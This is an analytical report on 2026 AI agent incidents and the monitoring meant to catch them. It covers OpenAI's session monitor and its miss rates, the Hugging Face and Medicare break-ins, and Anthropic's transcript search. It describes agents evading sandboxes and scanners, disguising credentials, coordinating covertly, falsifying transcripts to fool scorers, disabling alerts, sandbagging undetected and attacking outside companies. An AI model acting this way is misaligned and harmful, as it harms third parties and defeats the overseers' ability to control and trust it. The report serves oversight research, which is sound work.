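Over the five months, the monitor read tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered an alert at the highest level. According to OpenAI, the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others that would probably have gone unnoticed.

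If the total was 20 million sessions, there was one moderate alert for every 20,000 sessions, or about seven a day, which a small team can read. Even if every moderate alert had been false, the false-alarm rate at this level would have been only 0.005%.

Most of the behaviour the monitor found was overeager. In one case, an agent got an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into steps that each looked harmless, before switching to an approach that followed the rules. OpenAI found that its developer prompt had encouraged this. Rewording the prompt made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

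Other agents called copies of themselves to get around restrictions, or tried to upload files to the public internet. In one case, an automated process sent an agent hundreds of requests for the time, and the agent began replying with instructions to delete a folder of login keys. OpenAI attributed this to extreme confusion.

OpenAI found no sign of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation. That is some evidence against scheming, but it doesn't limit the harm an agent could do. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also just trying to finish a task. The attempts to get around restrictions were an early sign for anyone deciding how far to trust these agents, appearing months before OpenAI had to take a more persistent model offline.

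### What the monitor could have missed

The monitor's agreement with employees' reports is a poor test of its miss rate, because employees tend to report failures that are easy to see. A monitor could flag everything that employees report and still miss most failures, as in the invented figures below.

| Type of failure | Total | Reported by employees | Flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious, such as a deleted file | 20 | 10 | 20 |
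| Quiet, such as a copied password | 80 | 0 | 20 |
| All | 100 | 10 | 40 |

This monitor flags all 10 reported cases and another 30 that nobody reported, which matches the results OpenAI describes. But it misses the other 60 of the 100 failures. The comparison would be more informative if employees and the monitor detected failures independently, but both are likely to detect the obvious ones.

The number of reports also matters, but IT Brief UK's account omits it. If employees reported 10 cases and the monitor flagged them all, its true miss rate on such cases could still be as high as 26%. With 30 reports, the upper limit would be about 10%.

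OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on real traffic without more targeted tests. It tested the monitor on agents that try to sabotage code changes and reported perfect performance, but noted that the test was easier than real use in several respects.

The absence of top-level alerts is also hard to interpret. If the monitor catches a share d of top-level cases and flags none in n sessions, the 95% upper bound on their true rate is about 3/(nd). For 20 million sessions, the bound is one case in 6.7 million sessions if the monitor catches every case, but one in 67,000 if it catches only 1% of them. The value of d is most uncertain for scheming, because a scheming model would try to avoid detection.

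Severe failures could also have occurred even though there were no top-level alerts. The top level was for misalignment such as scheming, so an agent that carelessly deleted a live database might have received a lower grade.

### Sessions outside the review

These estimates apply only to sessions that the monitor read. If it did not read 0.1% of 20 million sessions, the estimates would leave out 20,000, and any that used custom setups may be riskier than standard sessions.

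A larger gap was outside the program. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, says the company had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the training of its most advanced models. It had not applied the monitoring to all training runs and other model uses that involved tools. The July attack on Hugging Face began in internal evaluations where the misalignment monitors were not active, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

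Monitoring of the coding agents was also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, reviewed the monitoring and found that it may have missed about 10% of the Codex traffic it should have covered between May and July. In March, OpenAI had reported a gap about a hundredth that size for an earlier period.

A gap like this is easier to find than a failure of judgement. OpenAI could have compared the number of agent actions in its logs with the number its monitor had read. It could also have planted a harmless test case in each type of session and checked whether an alert arrived.

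### The long-horizon model that OpenAI paused

Reviewing sessions only when they end works poorly for an agent that runs for days. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes what happened when employees used a model built to work alone for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a conjecture in geometry.

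Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but the new model often kept trying. In one test, it had to find a faster way to train a small language model, and OpenAI told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the public benchmark's instructions to post them to GitHub, a site for sharing code. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then published the results.

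OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record entries cited it. Nothing suggests that the leak hurt anyone, but a quick response would also have come too late if the model had published a customer's data.

In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then disguised the credential and said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

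OpenAI concluded that judging single actions was no longer enough, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. Its older monitor read whole sessions, but only after they ended. The new one follows a session while it is running, looks for signs that the model is getting around a limit, and can pause the session. If it does, the user inspects the work and decides whether to continue.

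This combines the broad view of a session review with an action check's ability to intervene. But it leaves the final decision to a user who may want the work finished, and people readily approved dangerous commands in Anthropic's trial. OpenAI could test for this by planting harmless violations and counting how often users let a paused session resume.

OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and trained the new model to remember them better. This is a reason to doubt that an agent with a clean record in short sessions will be as reliable in long ones. For example, an agent that respects a code freeze for 20 minutes may have forgotten it by the next day.

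OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity, but it gives no counts. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier actions in the replays, so some situations may not have tested the monitor.

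The grading of the misses is debatable. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it was allowed to stop on the machine, and the command failed only because it timed out. The damage might have been limited to one machine, but luck prevented it. A grade based on the outcome doesn't reflect such near misses. In another miss, the model tried and failed to get into other employees' computing environments.

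OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, praised both the pause and the candid report, but argued that catching escape attempts can't be a lasting solution if models keep getting better at escaping. He thinks OpenAI should use the incidents to find the underlying problem instead of patching each failure. The March results partly support him, since OpenAI had already fixed a prompt that encouraged workarounds and a later model still looked for them.

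### Less evidence in the chain of thought

Much of the monitor's value depends on agents writing down what they intend to do. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models often stated their intent to misbehave, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack", and that a second model could flag the misbehaviour by reading this reasoning. When OpenAI penalised such thoughts during training, most of the misbehaviour continued, but the models hid their intent.

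OpenAI therefore tries to keep its monitors from influencing what models learn. If a monitor flags a training run, the company leaves the model's reward unchanged, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*.

The chain of thought has become less informative. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its monitorability was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Astra's system card describes the change as "a substantial decrease", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

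OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and sometimes it could carry out sabotage undetected too. Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers told the model to hide, so it is better evidence of Astra's abilities than of its usual behavior.

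OpenAI found no sign that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and suggests that the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This is only partly reassuring, because a destructive action can be as simple as the single command that deleted PocketOS's database. A monitor can detect such a command in the tool calls, whatever the model writes beforehand. Losing readable reasoning matters more for actions that could be either innocent or harmful, such as copying a file to another server.

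The decline also complicates OpenAI's evidence that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. The number of flags depends on two things:

flags = misaligned sessions × share of them that the monitor detects

If Sol misbehaved in 20 sessions and the monitor detected 90% of them, it would have flagged 18. Astra's 9 flags could then mean that it misbehaved in 10 sessions and the monitor detected the same 90%, or that it misbehaved in 20 and the monitor detected only 45%. The second explanation is worth checking if the system that flagged the simulated sessions relied on the chain of thought. OpenAI also reports that Astra took fewer destructive and unauthorised actions in tests of browsing and office work, which makes a real improvement more likely. Grading both models' sessions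 on their actions alone would help show which explanation is right.

A simulation can also differ from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes all such tests as proxies, since a model may recognise a test and change its behaviour. Some models prone to doing this respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, although OpenAI had expected models to behave better when they knew they were being tested. It is therefore hard to predict whether a test will overstate or understate how well a model behaves in real use.

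Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models' thoughts to keep getting harder to monitor. It also cites a report by The Information that a new technique may have made the thoughts of OpenAI's latest model less transparent, which OpenAI disputes. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. One critic, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

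### Evidence from other sources

OpenAI has since added evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. By late October 2026, its review had up to four stages. Small classifiers first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A reviewing model then reads the recent conversation, and an investigating agent reconstructs any suspicious case. For sensitive work, another investigation compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation. A data transfer would leave a trace in the network logs even if the agent didn't mention it in its reasoning.

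The reviews of internal coding sessions changed in other ways as well:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When the monitor reads | Within 30 minutes of the session's end | After each turn, and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work |
| Evidence | Full conversation, including chain of thought | Conversation and chain of thought, then outside records for flagged cases |
| Alerts to staff | Teams investigate flagged cases | Urgent paging switched off |

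The last change is a setback for monitoring these sessions. According to Diario TI, OpenAI says false alarms prevent it from paging people around the clock about everything. Only problems in the training of its most advanced models can trigger a page at any hour. A fast automatic review of a coding session is much less useful if nobody reads the result until later.

Where paging is on, the system can respond quickly. In September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The report also describes a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

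OpenAI also sends its reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic that its classifiers don't flag, which is a good way to estimate how many harmful cases the classifiers miss. If the model finds 3 in that sample, the classifiers have probably missed about 60 in total. The estimate leaves out any cases that the reviewing model also misses. The method doesn't apply to internal coding sessions, which skip the classifiers and go straight to the reviewing model. To estimate misses there, people or a different kind of monitor would have to read a random sample of the sessions that the reviewing model hadn't flagged.

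In August, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

### Monitoring as part of a safety case

OpenAI doesn't expect monitoring alone to be enough. On 29 September, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines combine monitoring with containment and alignment training. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not employees' use of coding agents. But by November, OpenAI said it monitored all internal deployments that use tools.

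The three safeguards are easiest to compare in a simple calculation:

P(harm) = P(harmful attempt) × P(containment fails) × P(monitoring fails to stop it)

Each probability after the first applies only to cases where the previous step has happened. If an agent makes a harmful attempt in 1 of 10,000 sessions, containment fails in 1 of 100 such cases, and monitoring fails to stop 1 in 10 of those, harm occurs once in 10 million sessions. If the monitor never catches that kind of attempt, or nobody reads the alert in time, harm occurs once in a million sessions.

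The failures may also be correlated. An agent persistent enough to find a hole in its sandbox may be better than average at avoiding the monitor, so OpenAI can't simply multiply a miss rate from ordinary sessions by the other two figures. Agents can also damage the monitoring. In October, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had weakened and turned off alerts for an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks, and said it had no satisfying explanation, as ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reports.

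A convincing safety case would therefore need the monitor's miss rate on attempts that had already got past containment. In March, OpenAI could not measure this rate for real traffic. It now tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, but its October account of the system gives no detection rates. If OpenAI published how many of each type its monitors caught, and how long staff took to respond, outsiders could judge how far to rely on the monitoring.

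## OpenAI agents' break-ins at Hugging Face and an Australian health portal

OpenAI's session review covered its employees' coding agents, but not its tests of what new models can do. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI agents had also reportedly accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and OpenAI discovered this only in August.

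### From a closed test to an attack on another company

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability.

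Many of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, as 198 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. All the agents could download software from a shared internal server, and some discovered that they could also use it to leave messages for each other and reach the internet.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents on the shared server |
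| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the server |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the server |
| 4–7 July | The server fails under the agents' activity, and OpenAI replaces it and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
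| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's live systems, until Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on the new message board, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers ran on an experimental research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

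The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one worker to having administrator access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

The busiest phase of the attack ended at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Defenders didn't cause this, and the investigators don't know what did. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day.

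### What the agents were looking for

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report also describes them as trying to find solutions online. But Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

Within hours of starting the message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. They therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer, and hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags.

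The evidence on motive comes from a model that classified the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts, so most showed both. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these classifications carefully, and the model was GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the attack. The scorer was probably the stronger motive, but the exact split is uncertain.

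Whichever motive they had, the agents were willing to harm a third party to pass a test. Many recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious.

No agent alerted a human. A scan of the transcripts found only three to six that considered it. Some thought that reporting was not their task or saw no way to do it, and others posted their concerns on the message board. A developer could test whether agents would use a reporting channel if they had one, but this incident gives little reason to expect that they would.

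### Warning signs at OpenAI

OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The table lists the main signs and who could have seen them.

| Sign | Who could see it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| During training, the research model cheats and probes its environment more often | Anyone who searched the model's reasoning | OpenAI measured the increase only after the attack |
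| In May, supposedly isolated agents exchange messages and reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw both around 26 May | Agents went on using the server for both |
| On 27 June, agents scan the internal network | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop |
| From 26 June, agents control the shared server | Responders found this on 5 July, after the server had failed | OpenAI replaced the server and blocked the known weaknesses |
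| On 8 July, agents start a new message board and reach the internet | Anyone who read the transcripts or the server's folder names | None, as the misalignment monitors did not cover these tests |
| On 10 July, agents share Hugging Face credentials | Anyone who read the transcripts or the message board | None |
| From 11 July, agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security systems | Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July |

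The alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, was probably the best chance to prevent it. People investigated the alert and found its cause. Yet OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance.

Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents responsible came from runs that began on or after 7 July. OpenAI would also have had to deal with the model's behaviour. The research model had trained while the earlier message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded it for using tools in unintended ways. The repairs in early July blocked particular routes out, but the model still looked for others. Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server within two days of it coming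 online.

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. That rule would probably have stopped the run on 27 June.

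Most of what outsiders know about these signs comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) points out that the company limited the dates that METR and Redwood examined, and nearly all the transcripts they read were from 7 July or later. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR and Redwood took no payment, and they say the redactions left out nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. OpenAI has little reason to invent warnings that it missed, but there may be others it has not described.

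### Signs that appear only across many agents

Reviewing sessions one at a time could have caught much of this. When one agent discovered the message board, its reasoning included "We've found other agents!", which would be hard for a monitor to misread.

Other signs were spread across sessions. On the message board, agents shared a credential they had taken from Hugging Face's live systems, and an agent in a separate session used it to obtain cloud storage credentials. A reviewer who had only that agent's transcript would not see the break-in that produced the shared credential. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to give the others information. Viewed alone, such a session could look like an ordinary crash.

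Coordination was also much easier to see in the combined records. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. When one agent confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server, the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90%.

A developer can look for such patterns without understanding any agent's reasoning. It could count how many supposedly isolated agents write to the same unusual location, or raise an alert when the same outside credential appears in several sandboxes. Within three hours of the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. If a system's agents aren't expected to communicate with each other, two doing so should be enough to trigger an alert.

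An incident is also easier to detect when more agents take part. Suppose a session monitor misses 90% of the agents that use a forbidden message board. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all 53 is 0.9^53, or about 0.4%. The real chance would be higher, because most of the agents ran on the same model and the misses would be correlated. Still, a monitor too weak to protect against a single agent could be quite useful against a large group.

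Combining records also helps when agents falsify their own transcripts. Agents developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that had run, to deceive a scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests. Server logs provide an independent check only if the agents can't alter them. By 13 July, the agents had administrator control of the replacement server too, so the logs would have needed to be stored elsewhere.

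### Why Hugging Face noticed first

Hugging Face used a language model to separate real signals from routine noise in its security data. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the combination of several such signals revealed the intrusion.

An attack was easier to recognise at Hugging Face than at OpenAI, because nobody was supposed to be attacking Hugging Face's live systems. At OpenAI, thousands of agents were trying to exploit software because the test required it, so network scanning that would normally be alarming had an innocent explanation. This may be why the responders on 27 June let the run continue. Real harm is harder to recognise the more closely a test resembles it. The target of the activity is a better sign in such a test than the scanning itself, since ExploitGym gave agents no reason to contact Hugging Face's production servers.

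Hugging Face still took about two days to detect the break-in. The agents first obtained confidential information from its systems early on Saturday 11 July, and Hugging Face cut them off on Monday. It has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

The company then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, and advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

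Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI system had attacked it, but it still didn't know which model was involved. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

The connection emerged when OpenAI investigated another break-in, in which agents were taking over parts of the company's own research systems. A security tool flagged the unusual activity on 19 July, and staff then found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials, Hugging Face had already revoked two of them while responding to the attack on its systems. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records.

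Hugging Face had evidence of the attack, and OpenAI had the attackers' transcripts. If OpenAI had searched those transcripts for Hugging Face credentials on 16 July, it could have connected the attack to its own agents up to four days earlier. Searching for the name alone would have been less useful, because AI developers routinely download models and data from Hugging Face. Any developer that runs many agents could search their transcripts for a company's credentials whenever that company reports an attack by an unidentified AI system.

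### The Medicare portal and the delay in notifying the government

In the Medicare case, the reported access happened on 18 June. OpenAI discovered it in August and notified the Australian government on 10 September, and a parliamentary hearing followed in October. How serious the access was depends on whether the agents saw or changed anyone's records.

The case shows why it helps to separate detection delay from notification delay, which is the time between the responsible party learning of a harmful action and telling those affected. The Medicare ranges below cover any discovery date in August.

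| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| First harmful action | 11 July | 18 June |
| OpenAI learns of its role | 20 July | August |
| Detection delay | 9 days | 44–74 days |
| OpenAI notifies the other party | 20 July | 10 September |
| Notification delay | Less than a day | 10–40 days |
| Total | 9 days | 84 days |

Notification made less difference to Hugging Face, which had stopped the attack a week earlier, although it did learn who was responsible. A victim that hasn't noticed an attack can't close the weakness, check what the intruder saw or warn the people concerned until someone tells it. It may also lose evidence in the meantime. For example, if an operator keeps its access logs for 60 days, the logs of the break-in will be gone by the time a notice arrives 84 days later.

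Better monitoring shortens only the time the developer takes to detect a break-in. Reporting rules can limit the rest of the delay, which depends on how long the developer investigates and when it decides to tell the victim. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not have prevented most of the Medicare delay. Even if OpenAI had notified the government on the day it found out, at least 44 of the 84 days would already have passed.

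The access also came 23 days after an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. The two events may have been unrelated, but if OpenAI had searched recent sessions more widely in May, it might have monitored internet access more closely before 18 June. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched millions of past training and evaluation runs for misbehaviour, and Anthropic searched its own stored transcripts. OpenAI may have found the Medicare access through a search like this.

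### What this means for ordinary users' agents

The attack on Hugging Face is poor evidence of how often a customer's coding agent would do something similar. The main model was experimental, and OpenAI never intended to release it. OpenAI had removed safeguards, asked the agents to hack, given many of them tasks that were probably impossible and let some run for days. It also launched tens of thousands of them with access to the same server.

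OpenAI later repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that its customers' agents normally use, and found that the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI also ran Auto-review, its automatic check on Codex's actions, on some transcripts from the attack, and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

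These results are preliminary, and they come from OpenAI, which is defending its own products and chose the tests after the attack. A hundredfold reduction also matters less when many agents are running. If it had applied directly to the number of attackers, about 7 agents would have taken part instead of 700. Those 7 might still have done harm, since a single agent found the credentials that the others used, but so few agents might never have found each other.

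GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack is more relevant to customers because it is a commercial model. It ran without its usual safeguards, but it went beyond its task, as the experimental model did. The agents' behavior also resembles the incident at PocketOS, where a single agent met an obstacle during routine work, looked for a credential elsewhere and used it to delete a database. That agent had no message board and had not been told to hack anything.

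Agents in ExploitGym were more likely to use the message board when they had more room to reason, and 93% of the tasks they discussed there were ones no model had ever solved. A user who leaves an agent working overnight on an impossible task may create some of the same pressure. It would be sensible to limit how long an agent can keep trying and to tell it that reporting failure is acceptable. If an agent suddenly succeeds after being stuck for hours, its user should check how it did so before accepting the result.

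A company that runs hundreds of agents on shared servers has more reason to worry about them organising in secret than someone who runs one agent on a laptop, for whom the risk is small. OpenAI had given many of its agents the same login for the server where they exchanged messages. Separate logins and storage would make it harder for agents to pass messages or credentials to each other, and would show which agent was responsible if they did.

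## Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts for missed incidents

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching its stored transcripts for similar cases. It eventually found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of outside organisations. The oldest had gone unnoticed for at least six months. Anthropic first blamed the incidents mainly on a configuration mistake, but after further tests it concluded that the models had also behaved badly.

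### How the search grew

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search began on 23 July 2026, when the company started reviewing 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It halted all such tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July, although it could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. It published its findings on 30 July.

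The July search did not cover every relevant test. Anthropic had relied on AI agents to search the records because it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to examine, it found some that the search had missed, from tests that also turned out to have internet access. These transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January.

On 9 September, Anthropic reported a much wider search, covering about 481 million transcripts from security tests, other evaluations, training and helper agents. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. At five minutes each, a person would need more than 760,000 hours to review them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

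The search found all four known incidents again, but this is a weak test of it. Even if the four were a random sample, the search could still be missing up to 53% of all such incidents (the 95% upper limit). They were not a random sample, because Anthropic knew about them before it widened the search.

Reading a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the initial scan set aside would not help much. If 10 of them contained incidents, a sample of a million would have about a 2% chance of including one. Anthropic could learn more by planting artificial incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

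The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that almost no other developer could search on this scale, and that it still took until August to find an incident from January. However, the largest scan found no new break-ins, and Anthropic discovered the January incident by noticing a gap in its list of tests. A complete inventory of test environments, with a check of whether each could reach the internet, would have exposed that gap with far less effort.

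### The four incidents

All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a company that builds security tests, created all four, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. The prompts set no limits on where Claude could look and told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open. As is usual in such tests, Anthropic had left off the cyber safeguards that it ships with released models.

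Anthropic does not give an exact date for each incident, so the delays in the table are ranges.

| Model | What it did | When | Delay before Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside organisation's machine and read one person's personal information | January 2026 | 6–8 months |
| Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloading user data and deleting records | April or later | At most 16 weeks |
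| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of them to enter a company's database | April or later | At most 16 weeks |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognised the company as real | June | 3–8 weeks |

The damage was limited. The public registry removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, and Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. But the organisations harmed had never used these models, and the damage could easily have been worse.

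The organisation that Claude attacked in January learned of the attack in August or later, when its access logs may already have been deleted. A typical retention period for such logs is 90 days, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by a security company's executive.

Three of the models were stuck before they attacked anyone outside the test. Opus 4.7 had spent about 1,800 actions on its intended target without success. The research model's target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task was now impossible and tried to quit. The quit command failed because of another misconfiguration, and the model tried seven more times during the run. An alert on the first failed attempt to quit would have taken very little effort, and could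 have led someone to check the run before the break-in.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment. (The harness is the software that runs the test.) The models had wrongly been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, and they wrote in their reasoning that they were in a simulation. Anthropic accepted that they believed this and called the belief arguably reasonable. It criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone, but was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

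By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude said. It now saw two forms of misalignment:

- **Biased reasoning:** the model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing.
- **Recklessness:** the model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

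Anthropic had seen milder forms of both before. For example, in a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 had described price fixing as unethical and then rationalised doing it. The company found no sign that the models in the four incidents had goals beyond the task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what they had done.

The July explanation was itself a case of misplaced trust, because Anthropic relied too heavily on the models' accounts of themselves. It had investigated for only a week so that it could disclose the incidents promptly, which was in the victims' interest. It could have published the facts just as quickly without drawing a conclusion about the models' motives.

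### The same evidence without its context

To check whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, Anthropic showed each result that the model had received during the incident to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted only three results, or about 1%, that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

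Some of this difference is justified, because the prompt had told Mythos 5 that it had no internet access and the separate copies did not have that information. Anyone told this should need more evidence before concluding that the internet is real. But enough evidence can outweigh the prompt. Suppose the prompt made a simulation 1,000 times as likely as the real internet, and each result was twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. If the results were independent, ten of them would bring the odds to about even, and 20 would make the real internet about 1,000 times as likely as a simulation.

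Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, but no particular number of results had to settle whether its environment was simulated. The results were not independent evidence, because a thorough simulation would imitate all of them. A careful agent would have tested directly whether the environment was simulated before publishing anything harmful, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically.

The research model ran such tests at length and wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. It interpreted 31% of the evidence from this period as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

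### Questions put to the models

Anthropic also paused the transcripts at many points and inserted a question, as if a person had interrupted the run. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when Mythos 5 published the package, around action 1,400, even though it had by then seen much more evidence that the internet was real.

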